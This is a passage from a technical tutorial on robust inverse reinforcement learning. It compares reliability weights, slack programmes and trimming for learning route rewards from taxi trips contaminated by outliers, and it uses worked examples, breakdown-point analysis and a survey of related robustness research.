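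Mixing Gaussians whose variances τ have the density (c² / 2) exp(−c² τ / 2) gives a Laplace distribution with rate c, a standard identity that Park and Casella (2008) use for Bayesian regression. Matching the two expressions gives c = β. The variances lead to the same conclusion, since the mixture has variance 2/β², the average of τ, whereas the printed density has variance 2/β⁴, which is equal only when β = 1.

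The algorithm is consistent with the mixture, since its weight update contains β, as a rate of β requires. The exponent in the printed density is therefore probably an error. In the experiments β² is 1.5, so the rate is 1.22. Code based on the printed density would use a rate of 1.5, which lowers the prior probability of a weight below 0.1 from 16% to 10%. That code would be somewhat less likely to discount a trajectory.

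### Alternating between the weights and the reward

Zheng and colleagues fit the weights and the reward with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model. They fix β in advance, and the steps of their algorithm are as follows.

1. Choose an initial reward R and compute Q\* for it.
2. For each observation, start with a Gaussian prior on g with mean zero and variance 1/a. Multiply it by the likelihood of the observed action, find the peak of the product for g ≥ 0 and approximate the product by a Gaussian centred there.
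3. Draw samples of g from this Gaussian, reweight them to correct for the approximation, and use them to estimate b, the expected value of g².
4. Set a = β / √b, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until a and b settle.
5. Use the last set of samples to estimate the expected values of α and α².
6. Draw samples from the posterior distribution of the reward, using these expected values in the likelihood, and set R to the average sample. Return to step 2 with the new R and its Q\*, and stop when R no longer changes.

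The mixture of Gaussians makes step 2 practical because the product has only one peak when the prior is Gaussian. With the Laplace prior itself, the product can have both a peak and a trough for g ≥ 0, which a single Gaussian would approximate badly. Step 4 then recovers the long tail by adapting the variance to each observation. If a trajectory fits the reward poorly, b grows, a shrinks, and the wider prior lets g move further from zero.

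Step 6 needs another approximation because the expected logarithm of the sum in the Boltzmann formula has no closed form. Zheng and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that depends only on the expected values of α and α². Exact EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but this algorithm loses that guarantee because it uses the bound, sampling, and an average reward instead of the best one. Running it from several initial rewards and comparing the results is therefore sensible.

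Zheng and colleagues also add a factor η that multiplies the logarithm of the prior. Their algorithm implements this by raising the likelihood to the power 1/η. The two versions peak at the same g, but with η = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the second distribution is narrower, so the expected weights can differ.

### One atypical driver

Consider a driver from the fictitious fleet who takes the main road on one trip out of 10. Suppose the current reward is the true one for typical drivers, w = 2, and all 10 trips share one weight, as if they were 10 decisions in a single trajectory. The log-likelihood of the trips is

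ln P = 2α − 10 ln(1 + exp(2α))

At α = 1 this is −19.3. It rises to −12.1 at α = 0.5 and to −6.9 at α = 0, where the driver chooses each option with equal probability. The trips are about 230,000 times more probable under random choice than under typical driving. The prior favors a higher α but is far too weak to have much effect. With a rate of 1.22 and without the factor η, the expected weight is 0.05, compared with 0.14 under the Gaussian prior of the same height.

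The same calculation for other drivers gives the following expected weights under the Laplace prior.

| Main-road trips out of 10 | Expected weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

Even a driver who takes the main road on all 10 trips has a weight below 1, because 10 trips are too few to rule out a slightly lower reliability. Drivers with typical preferences who by chance take the main road only six or seven times lose about half their weight or more.

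Sharing one weight across the trips makes a large difference. If each trip had its own weight, as in Zheng and colleagues' basic model, the expected weight would be 0.42 for every side-road trip and 0.67 for every main-road trip, whoever the driver was.

For the fleet at 10% contamination, maximum likelihood using the weights in the table gives w = 2.66 with the 10 atypical drivers and 2.69 without them. This calculation uses the expected number of drivers at each count and treats the expected weights as known. The ordinary fit gives 1.42 with the atypical drivers and 2.00 without them. The weighting therefore removes nearly all of their influence, but it also changes the scale of the reward. Typical drivers have weights below 1, so w has to be larger to produce the same choices. For a driver with nine main-road trips, 0.84 × 2.66 is about 2.2, which corresponds to a main-road probability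 of 90%. An analyst who compares rewards between fleets should compare these products, or rescale the rewards first.

### Random choice and the opposite preference

The lowest weight the model allows is zero, which means random choice, and it describes the driver with one main-road trip rather badly. Random choice would produce about five main-road trips, but this driver consistently avoids the main road. With w = −2 and full reliability, the log-likelihood would be −3.3, so the opposite preference makes the trips about 39 times more probable than random choice does. Under the shared reward, the best-fitting α would be −1.1, which is outside the permitted range.

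The model can therefore stop this driver from distorting the reward, but it cannot represent what the driver wants. A driver who consistently prefers the side road and a driver who chooses by coin toss both get a low weight. With only 10 trips, the coin-tosser's weight is somewhat higher, at about 0.20, but both weights approach zero with more trips. Telling the two drivers apart requires a second reward.

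The later paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each demonstrator i a non-negative precision βᵢ and a reward bias εᵢ. Demonstrator i acts on the weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is the shared reward. In the two-road example, θ = 2 and ε = −4 correctly describe the atypical driver as someone who reliably prefers the side road.

This flexibility makes the shared reward harder to identify. Adding 1 to θ and subtracting 1 from every εᵢ changes no driver's behaviour, and Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the likelihood allows a shared reward of zero with a separate reward for each person. They discourage this with a penalty on the squared size of the biases. In the fleet with 90 drivers at w = 2 and 10 at w = −2, the θ with the smallest sum of squared biases is the average, 1.6, so the atypical drivers still shift the shared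 reward. Penalising absolute values would give the median, 2. This resembles the choice between a Gaussian and a Laplace prior, and the absolute value again seems more suitable when there are a few large deviations.

Beliaev and Pedarsani compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL on a grid world, where an agent moves from cell to cell. They varied the precision and bias of five simulated demonstrators over 121 settings, and their method's policies performed 30.3% better on average. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators were precise but had biased rewards, the case that a single reliability weight handles worst. They give no guarantee that the method recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL, and none of their experiments involve driving.

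A single weight for each trajectory can also be too coarse when a driver pays close attention to speed but ignores tolls, because lowering the weight would discard the good evidence about speed. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead uses a separate rationality value for each feature, with low values for features the demonstrator probably overlooked. It also uses different values for demonstrations collected after directing the person's attention to those features. Collecting new demonstrations is feasible when teaching a robot, but a fleet operator working from old GPS records cannot ask drivers for new trips.

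### The grid-world test

Zheng and colleagues first tested their method on grid worlds of various sizes, in which the agent has to reach a terminal cell at the lowest total cost. They drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution with variance 100 and simulated many agents with the Boltzmann model. Each trajectory had one weight, α, for all its actions. They made a random 10% of the trajectories anomalous by drawing α from a Beta(10, 90) distribution, which has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.03. For the other trajectories, they drew α from Beta(90, 10), which has mean 0.9 and the same standard deviation.

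These two groups behave very differently. If one action is worth 10 more than another, a reliable agent prefers it by odds of about 8,100 to 1, but an anomalous agent by only 2.7 to 1. All agents share the same reward, which the anomalous ones follow less consistently, so the test contains no agent with a different goal. The data therefore come from almost the same model that the method fits.

The comparison included two other methods. One was the same algorithm with a Gaussian prior on g, set to the same height at zero as the Laplace prior. The other was ordinary Bayesian IRL, which trusts every trajectory equally. Zheng and colleagues used four metrics:

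- the mean squared error between the learned and true rewards;
- discounted cumulative gain, a ranking score that measures how well the learned action probabilities reproduce the true order of the actions in each state;
- the average inferred weight of reliable trajectories divided by that of anomalous ones;
- the area under the curve (AUC) for detection, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen reliable trajectory receives a higher weight than a randomly chosen anomalous one.

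The Laplace version was best on all four, and ordinary Bayesian IRL performed poorly throughout. In a comparison on one grid, the Laplace version also detected noisy trajectories better than the Gaussian version as the EM rounds progressed. All of these results appear only in plots, with no errors, AUC values or confidence intervals in the text. The plots show the order of the methods, but the exact size of the differences can't be read from them.

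The comparison with the Gaussian version is more informative because it changes only the prior, but the two rates in the paper leave some doubt about it. If Zheng and colleagues matched the height to the printed density, the Gaussian's standard deviation was 0.53 instead of 0.65, which would have made that version less tolerant of outliers than a fair match.

The detection scores for ordinary Bayesian IRL also depend on averaging the action likelihoods in each trajectory, which hides rare but informative choices. If a trip has 50 decisions, and one is a turn with a probability of 0.001 while the other 49 are near-certain, the average is still about 0.98. Summing log-likelihoods would penalise that turn heavily, so part of the joint method's advantage in detection may come from the poor scoring method used for the baseline.

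In the bachelor's thesis *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) later measured how similar noise affects maximum-entropy IRL without weights. The experiments used a grid of 25 cells and 200 trajectories per run, with anomalous agents that deliberately avoided the best action about half of the time. The error in the reward grew roughly linearly with the share of anomalous agents. Yet the learned reward always led to the goal, and the paths were nearly identical to the optimal ones except at the highest share of anomalies. Reliability weights may therefore add little for an operator who only wants good routes through a simple network, but they matter more when the reward itself is of interest or serves as the standard for judging drivers.

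Deliberate deviations can do more harm. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis on automated driving, describes training data that mixes a minority of adversarial trajectories with a majority of safe ones. The learned reward partly reflects the adversarial intent and leads to more collisions than a safe expert would cause. Koev adds a term that steers the reward towards social behaviour chosen by the designer. A reliability weight doesn't require the designer to choose this behaviour, but it relies on most drivers being safe.

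### The Shenzhen taxi test

The second test used real taxi trips in a part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. Zheng and colleagues selected over 3,000 trajectories and withheld 15% for testing. The test trajectories all came from taxis with passengers, while 10% of the training trajectories came from empty taxis or contained obvious detours labelled by people. All trips shared the same segment rewards, but each destination required its own planning problem because the terminal state differs.

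Nobody knows the true cost of a road segment, so Zheng and colleagues could not measure the error in the reward. Instead, they checked how well each method predicted the withheld trips, again using the average likelihood of the actions. For their method, the negative logarithm of this average was concentrated around 0.04, which corresponds to an average probability of 96% for each observed action. The other two methods did clearly worse, but their distributions appear only in a plot. Many road segments offer few ways to continue, which makes a high average easier to reach, so the comparison between methods is more meaningful than the 96%.

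For detection, they built four training sets from four different days and measured how well each method identified the empty taxis. Their method had the highest AUC, though these results too are available only as a plot. This is the stronger of the two tests for outlier detection because empty taxis pursue a different goal. The model can represent them only as unreliable, but that was enough to help separate them from occupied taxis. It is less clear how well the method finds fraud, because the test targeted empty taxis rather than drivers who take a slightly longer route to raise the fare.

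Zheng and colleagues also varied β² from 0.5 to 4.0, which corresponds to a rate from 0.71 to 2, and plotted the effect on detection. They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to β but may deteriorate when β is large, because the prior then allows for fewer outliers. Ignoring η, the prior probability of a weight below 0.1 falls from 34% to 5% over this range, while 10% of the trips in the training data were anomalous. As a rough guide, an analyst can choose a rate at which this probability is at least as high as the share of outliers they expect.

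The values β² = 1.5 and η = 0.5 came from what the paper calls careful tuning in the grid worlds, where the true weights were known. The taxi test reused these values, and it is reassuring that they carried over to real data without labels. But each trajectory in the grid worlds had a single weight, so anyone using these settings with a separate weight for every action should check them again.

### Choosing between weights and slack

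Reliability weights and slack variables are related despite their different formulas. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's method for a fully known optimal policy gives the most probable reward in Bayesian IRL under a Laplace prior on the rewards. The method's L1 penalty corresponds to the logarithm of that prior. Zheng and colleagues place a Laplace prior on the deviations of individual observations, which is similar to the slack programme's linear penalty on each violation.

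A single extreme trajectory can affect the fit more with slack than with a reliability weight. Slack keeps growing with the size of the violation, while the loss in the weighted model levels off, because a trajectory with zero weight is as probable as under random choice and the penalty for a large g rises only slowly. For the atypical driver with one main-road trip, increasing w from 2 to 4 would lower the log-likelihood from −19.3 to −36.2 at full weight but leave it at −6.9 at zero weight.

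| | Linear programme with slack | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| Main computation | A linear programme, solved again as competing routes are added | Sampling of rewards in every EM round |
| Settings to choose | Margin, L1 penalty and bound on the reward | Prior rate β, factor η and prior on the reward |
| Output for each trajectory | Slack of zero or more, in units of reward | Expected weight between 0 and 1 |
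| Dependence on the starting point | None for the optimal value, given the routes | Possible |
| Model of variation in typical driving | None, apart from the margin | Boltzmann probabilities |

The linear programme needs less computation than sampling the reward. Zheng and colleagues found that inferring the weights took little computation, as each estimate needed fewer than 80 samples on average and the inner loop usually settled within 10 iterations. The reward update is likely to take longer, because every proposed reward needs its own Q\*. To reduce this work, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler keeps track of the current optimal policy and repairs it with a few planning steps when a new reward makes it suboptimal. For a uniform prior and suitably small rewards, they prove that the number of sampling steps grows with the square of the number of states. For 500 road segments the square is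 250,000, and the sampling starts again in each EM round and has to cover every destination.

Weights are easier to interpret than slack because they have a fixed range. However, a weight estimates how consistently a driver follows the shared reward, and it also depends on the number of trips, the prior and the scale of the rewards, so a weight of 0.05 does not mean a 5% probability that the driver is typical. Slack has units of reward and can show how large a detour was, which is hard to tell from a weight close to zero. When the fleet is small enough to run both methods, a trajectory with high slack and a low weight is a stronger candidate for review than one flagged by only one method.

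## How many outliers the joint fit can tolerate

In the fictitious fleet, the slack programme and the reliability weights both kept the preference for the main road when 10 of the 100 drivers were atypical. Zheng and colleagues' experiments also used 10%. Analysts rarely know what share of real data is contaminated, so they need to know roughly when a joint fit starts to fail. That depends on how many outliers there are, how extreme they are, and whether they agree with one another.

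### Contamination models and the breakdown point

Robust statistics has two standard models of contamination. In Huber's model, the data come from

(1 − ε)P + εZ

where P is the distribution of typical observations, Z can be any other distribution and ε is the contamination share. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) applies this model to reinforcement learning, with an adversary who corrupts less than half of the observed rewards. The remaining observations are still a random sample of typical behaviour.

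The adversarial model drops that last property. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) describes a version in which an adversary can choose up to a fraction ε of the samples, including the most informative ones, and replace them with anything. Huber's model suits a fleet in which some drivers have their own reasons for taking odd routes, but the adversarial model is safer if someone may have tampered with the records.

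The breakdown point is the smallest share of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is one half for a median and zero for an average, because a single observation can move an average any distance. In the running example, the reward difference d lies between −1 and 1 and cannot move arbitrarily far, so breakdown means that its sign reverses.

Shahmoradi and Lee (2019), in *Quantile Inverse Optimization*, apply a similar idea to inverse linear programming, which infers a linear programme's objective from observed decisions. In one example, the objective inferred from four points in a square rewards only the vertical coordinate, but adding a single outlier makes it reward only the horizontal one. They warn that if 10% of the observations are errors far from the rest, those errors can pull the inferred objective towards them however large the dataset is.

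### Why a rival group breaks the fit at one half

Suppose that 50 drivers have w = 2 and 50 have w = −2. The main-road drivers could be typical and the others outliers, or the reverse. Both cases produce the same records with the same probabilities, so any method gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in one of them, however many trips are recorded.

*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) makes this exchange argument for estimation in general. If outliers outnumber good samples, the outliers can all come from the same kind of distribution as the good samples, but with a parameter arbitrarily far from the true one. *List-Decodable Subspace Recovery* (2020) likewise states that the answer is unique only if more than half the samples are clean.

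The slack programme shows what an analyst would see near this limit. As before, x is a driver's share of main-road trips minus the share of side-road trips, on average 0.76 for typical drivers and −0.76 for atypical ones. With k atypical drivers out of 100 and d between −0.66 and 0.66, the total slack is

50 − 0.76 d (100 − 2k)

| Atypical drivers | Best d | Slack of each typical driver | Slack of each atypical driver | Total slack |
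|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.66 | 0 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 50 | anything from −0.66 to 0.66 | 0 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.0 | 50 |
| 60 | −0.66 | 1.0 | 0 | 40 |

When 50% of drivers are atypical, the total slack is 50 for every d in the range. A solver will still return one value, often an end of the range, which can look like a clear preference. An L1 penalty of any size would select d = 0, with a slack of 0.5 for everyone. At 60% the sign reverses, and the programme flags the 40 typical drivers and none of the atypical ones. The total slack is the same as at 40%, so the quality of the fit does not reveal the error.

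The L1 penalty can remove the preference with even fewer atypical drivers. The gain from raising d falls from 60.9 per unit at 10% contamination to 15.2 at 40%. A penalty of λ = 20 leaves d nonzero at 10% but sets it to zero once there are 37 atypical drivers.

The same symmetry affects reliability weights. With 50% outliers and a prior that treats positive and negative rewards alike, for any solution w, −w fits equally well. The starting point of the EM algorithm then determines which group gets the low weights.

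The limit can also be below one half. Near d = 0 the total slack is 50 − d Σxᵢ, so the sign of d depends only on whether Σxᵢ is positive. If the outliers never take the main road, each has x = −1, and 44 of them make the expected sum negative under Huber's model. An adversary who replaces typical drivers, starting with those who made the most main-road trips, needs only 40 outliers.

The pooled maximum-likelihood estimate changes sign at exactly the same sum. Below that sum, the joint fit preserves the strength of the preference much better than the pooled estimate does, but it cannot change where the preference reverses.

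### Outliers that disagree with one another

The exchange argument applies only when outliers consistently follow a rival reward. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 drivers choose by coin toss and only 10 prefer the main road. The coin-tossers have an average x of zero, so the expected sum is 7.6, with a standard deviation of about 3. The slack programme therefore finds the correct sign about 99% of the time, despite 90% contamination. It can recover the reward of a consistent minority when the other drivers have no consistent preference in common, although that reward could hardly be called "shared".

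Drivers with unrelated goals may still bias the learned reward in the same direction. If one detours to a favourite café and another to avoid a bridge, both drive further than the shortest route, so both lower the estimated penalty for distance.

Research on preference labels has tested scattered errors at a larger scale. A person compares two pieces of behaviour and labels the better one. The usual Bradley-Terry model treats this as a Boltzmann choice, with a probability that depends on the difference in reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the reward still improved with more comparisons in much the same way as without noise. The results followed the predicted trend slightly less closely, and the theory requires more comparisons before the trend appears.

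If the rate of random swaps, ε, is known, an analyst can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction for language-model training. It subtracts the expected contribution of swapped labels and divides by 1 − 2ε, so it fails at ε = 0.5, where the denominator is zero.

The same idea works in the two-road fleet, because atypical drivers take the main road exactly as often as typical drivers take the side road. At 10% contamination the observed main-road share is 80.46%, and

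(0.8046 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.8808

which recovers w = 2. At 40% the denominator is 0.2, so a sampling error of 1.6 percentage points becomes 8. The correction is also sensitive to a wrong ε. An analyst who assumes 20% when the true share is 10% gets a corrected share of 101%, which no reward can produce. The method does not identify any outliers either, so it cannot replace a joint fit.

### A few extreme trajectories can reverse the result

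In the next example, contamination is again 10%, but x measures distance instead of the share of trips. If the two roads run side by side for ten times as far on the atypical drivers' trips, those drivers have an x of −7.6, while typical drivers still have 0.76.

Raising d by one unit would reduce the typical drivers' total slack by 68.5 but increase the atypical drivers' by 76. The programme therefore lowers d below zero until the atypical drivers reach the margin, at d = −0.5 / 7.6, or about −0.07. Each of the 90 typical drivers then has a slack of 0.55, and the 10 atypical drivers have none. A single driver with x below about −75 would reverse the sign of d. Without a limit on x, the breakdown point is one divided by the number of drivers, which approaches zero as the fleet grows.

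This example combines masking and swamping, two classic failures of outlier detection that *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) defines for linear regression. In masking, outliers hide one another, because even when the analyst leaves one out, the others still distort the fit. In swamping, outliers distort the fit so much that good observations look like outliers.

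She and Owen give each observation its own outlier term and put an L1 penalty on these terms, much as the slack programme does with trajectories. They show that this is equivalent to using Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, and that the method's breakdown point is zero. On an artificial dataset of 75 cases, the method missed all 10 outliers and flagged four good cases. No choice of penalty avoided flagging those four.

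The difficulty comes from leverage, the influence an observation has because its features are unusual. *Robust Linear Regression* (2014), a review, notes that methods of this kind do not resist high-leverage outliers. The long trips in the example have high leverage because each has ten times the usual feature difference.

### Normalising, capping and trimming

The simplest remedy is to normalise by distance, which brings the atypical drivers' x back to −0.76 and the best d back to 0.66. If every x lies between −1 and 1, reversing the sign under Huber's model again takes at least 44 drivers. A trip of ordinary length can still have high leverage if its tolls or hard braking are extreme, so each feature may need its own limit.

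A capped loss directly limits the penalty for each trajectory. Suppose the programme counts any slack above 1 as 1. In the extreme example, the total is then 10 at the correct solution, d = 0.66, and 49.5 at d = −0.07.

That solution is harder to find because the capped problem is no longer a linear programme and has two local minima, at d = −0.07 and d = 0.66. Between them, the total rises to 50.5 at d = 0.07. A solver that moves downhill from d = 0 ends at −0.07, and one that starts from the uncapped solution stays there. A solver that starts at d = 0.5 ends at 0.66.

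She and Owen's remedy is hard thresholding, which sets each outlier term to either zero or the full residual. A flagged observation therefore has no influence on the fit. The method found all 10 outliers in the 75-case dataset and flagged no other cases. They usually start it from a preliminary robust regression, because this problem also has local optima. Zheng and colleagues' reliability weights already behave much like a capped loss.

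Trimming leaves out a preset number of the worst-fitting observations. The standard example is the trimmed mean, which *Multitask Learning and Bandits via Robust Statistics* (2021) computes by sorting the samples and dropping an equal share at both ends. A fleet analyst could fit the reward, drop the 10 drivers with the most slack, refit to the rest, and repeat. If the procedure starts at d = 0.66, it drops the 10 atypical drivers, who each have a slack of 5.5. If it starts at d = −0.07, it drops 10 typical drivers, and refitting to the other 90 gives −0.07 again.

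Shahmoradi and Lee avoid this dependence on the starting point by using an integer programme to choose the observations. At least a share θ of the observations must be within a distance τ of optimal. They prove that lowering θ never makes the set of solutions less stable, but doing so can leave more than one acceptable objective. In their four-point example, both objectives are acceptable when θ = 50% and τ = 0.3. They use a second criterion to choose among the acceptable objectives, and prove that this problem is NP-hard.

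With 40 atypical drivers, the analyst has to drop at least 40 drivers but fewer than 60. Dropping 60 would leave the programme only 40 drivers to fit, and it could then fit the atypical ones perfectly.

Several methods for learning from imperfect data need a similar setting. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021) weights each demonstration and requires the weights to sum to the number of demonstrations the analyst trusts. *RoDiF* (2026), which trains robots from preference labels, can ignore up to a preset share of the labels. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) always treats half of the data as noisy and then repairs it. In a fleet with 10% contamination, flagging half the drivers would wrongly flag at least 40% of the fleet.

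### A guarantee for imitation with corrupted data

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proves a result for the batch-median method that Werner's survey describes. The method learns a policy from state-action pairs without estimating a reward. The paper defines corruption as an adversary changing any fraction ε < 0.5 of the pairs to arbitrary values.

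Ordinary behaviour cloning chooses the policy with the lowest average negative log-likelihood. Liu and colleagues replace this average with a median of means:

1. Divide the pairs at random into batches of size b, with b ≤ 1/(3ε).
2. For each batch j, compute the average negative log-likelihood ℓⱼ(π) of the candidate policy π and the same quantity for a rival policy π′.
3. Take the median over batches of ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′).
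4. Choose π to make this median small while choosing π′ to make it large.

The limit on b ensures that at most a third of the batches contain a corrupted pair, so the median comes from a clean majority. But a batch needs at least one pair, so the rule can only hold for ε up to one third. At 10% corruption it allows batches of up to three pairs, and at 20% it allows only single pairs.

The theorem assumes a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With high probability, the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's is at most of order

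log(|Π| / δ) / N + τ

where N is the number of pairs, δ sets the probability of failure and τ is the final value of the objective. The distance is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of actions. The first term matches ordinary behaviour cloning on clean data. The second includes a part proportional to ε, so more data need not bring the error to zero, and another part due to imperfect optimisation. A further theorem bounds the loss in return by the square root of this expression, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)².

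Liu and colleagues tested the robust method on four simulated robots, using 60,000 pairs with 0% to 20% of them corrupted. They corrupted randomly chosen pairs by replacing the actions with either the extreme values −1 and 1 or random values between them. On corrupted data, the robust method performed nearly as well as ordinary behaviour cloning did on clean data, while ordinary cloning failed. At 15% corruption, ordinary cloning still failed when the sample was increased from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. The robust method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's performance as ordinary cloning took on clean data.

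The definition of corruption covers whole trips, because an adversary could change every pair in them. The experiments, however, corrupted pairs at random, so they don't show how the method would handle data in which 20% of drivers consistently pursue another goal.

The fit can also produce a good policy from a bad reward estimate. In the two-road fleet without atypical drivers, 68% of random batches of three trips contain only main-road trips, and at 10% contamination the expected figure is still 52%. When more than half of the batches contain only main-road trips, the median batch does too, so its loss keeps falling as w grows. The resulting policy always takes the main road, which differs from typical behaviour on only 12% of trips, but the estimated reward difference is infinite.

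Liu and colleagues also found that their method outperformed one that repeatedly reweights each pair by its likelihood under the previous policy. They explain that if outliers have large weights in one round, reweighting increases their influence in the next, while informative but unusual expert actions lose weight. Reliability weights for drivers carry a similar risk when the first reward is poor.

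### Sparse outlier terms in reward learning

Preference learning has a closer counterpart to the slack programme. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an outlier term δᵢ to each comparison:

P(label i) = σ(Δᵢ + δᵢ)

Here σ is the logistic function and Δᵢ is the reward of the preferred behaviour minus that of the rejected one. They alternate between updating the reward and updating the outlier terms, with an L1 penalty λ on the size of each term. For a given reward, the best term is

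δᵢ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − Δᵢ)

This is the same formula as for a trajectory's slack, with ln(1/λ − 1) as the margin. At λ = 0.1 the margin is about 2.2, so even a correctly ranked pair gets a positive term if its reward difference is below 2.2. At λ = 0.5 the margin is zero, and only pairs that the reward ranks contrary to their label get a positive term.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the reward is at most of order (s + K)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, K the number of state-action combinations and n the number of labels. The bound approaches zero only if s grows more slowly than n, so it does not guarantee a consistent estimate for a fleet with a constant 10% of outliers. The proof also assumes that the reward and the size of each corruption are bounded, which excludes the arbitrarily extreme trajectories that break the slack programme.

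The theorem sets λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the log-likelihood over the labels but sums the penalties. At this value, the penalty on a nonzero outlier term always exceeds the gain in likelihood, so every term is zero and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem thus shows that rare, limited corruption does little harm. Evidence that the outlier terms help has to come from the experiments, which use a weaker penalty.

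In one experiment with simulated robots, Bukharin and colleagues reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest true difference in reward. The scores below are returns relative to training with the true reward, averaged over 10 runs.

| Labels reversed | Ant, ordinary fit | Ant, outlier terms | HalfCheetah, ordinary fit | HalfCheetah, outlier terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
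| 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The outlier terms usually helped a little, but both methods collapsed when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Reversing the clearest comparisons does much more harm than random noise, just as the long trips did more harm than ordinary side-road trips in the fleet.

Later work extends this approach but still requires outliers to be rare. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) uses groups of outlier terms for rankings with several objectives. Its method learns at the same rate as on clean data when the number of corrupted samples grows only logarithmically. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) lets an adversary reverse at most C labels after seeing them, but assumes the learner knows an upper bound on that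 number in advance.

Two recent results are closer to IRL. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who repeatedly recommends an option and then sees an expert's choice. In a corrupted round, the expert's choice is worse than the recommendation by the expert's own criterion. If these shortfalls add up to at most C, the learner's total loss is on the order of the number of features plus C. The learner needs to know an upper bound on C. It may also recommend well without identifying the expert's reward. If each round is a trip and a constant share of trips are corrupted, C grows with the number of trips, so the guarantee limits the average loss per trip but does not ensure that it shrinks to zero.

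Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine demonstrations from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared level of suboptimality. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator is as good as declared, and one of their guarantees holds even if no demonstrator is near-optimal. But the declared levels have to be right. In the two-road example with a true d of 1, a typical driver loses 0.12 per trip compared with always taking the main road. If the analyst declares this level for an atypical driver too, the method rules out every d above 0.14, including the true value.

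### When most trajectories are outliers

If fewer than half of the trajectories follow the reward of interest, a method may still return a short list of candidate rewards that includes one close to that reward. Statisticians call this list-decodable learning. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) surveys it for mean estimation, and *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) studies it for regression when most of the data are outliers.

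A small trusted sample can then select the right candidate. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives the number of trusted points needed as roughly log(1/α), where α is the clean share. In the two-road fleet with 60% atypical drivers, trimming 60 drivers and starting from both sides gives two candidates, d = 0.66 and d = −0.66. One driver known to be typical would usually be enough to choose between them, since 10 trips almost always show which road a driver prefers.

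The list may contain only rough estimates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier efficient algorithms had errors of at least order √log(1/α), even for well-behaved data, and studies how to reduce them. None of these works fits a reward to driving data. Mixture models are a more direct option for a fleet with a few distinct groups, but outliers can outnumber a group, a difficult case that *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) addresses.

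### A test with seeded outliers

An analyst can measure the tolerance of a particular fit by adding outliers whose identity is known:

1. Choose a reference reward. Simulating typical trips from a known reward on the real road network allows an exact comparison. With recorded trips, the fit before seeding has to serve as the reference.
2. Create several kinds of outlier, such as drivers with a shared rival goal, drivers who choose at random, and drivers with unusually long detours.
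3. Add each kind separately at shares from 5% to 60%. To make up a share s of the final data, n original trajectories need n·s/(1 − s) outliers, so 100 trajectories need about 5 for a share of 5% and 150 for 60%.
4. Refit the reward from several starting points, including zero, the ordinary fit and the ordinary fit with its signs reversed. Record every solution as well as the one with the best objective.
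5. Plot the reward error, the share of missed outliers and the share of typical drivers with false flags against the seeded share. Repeat with new random outliers to see how much the curves vary.

Many rewards describe the same behaviour, so the reward error should compare differences between routes, on a common scale. We can calculate the expected results directly for the slack programme on the two-road fleet. The following figures are for 100 drivers in total and allow for chance variation over 10 trips. We flag any driver with slack above 0.6.

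| Seeded drivers with the opposite preference | Fitted d | Missed outliers | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 50 | −0.50 to 0.50 | 1.2 to 50 | 0 to 49 |
| 60 | −0.50 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

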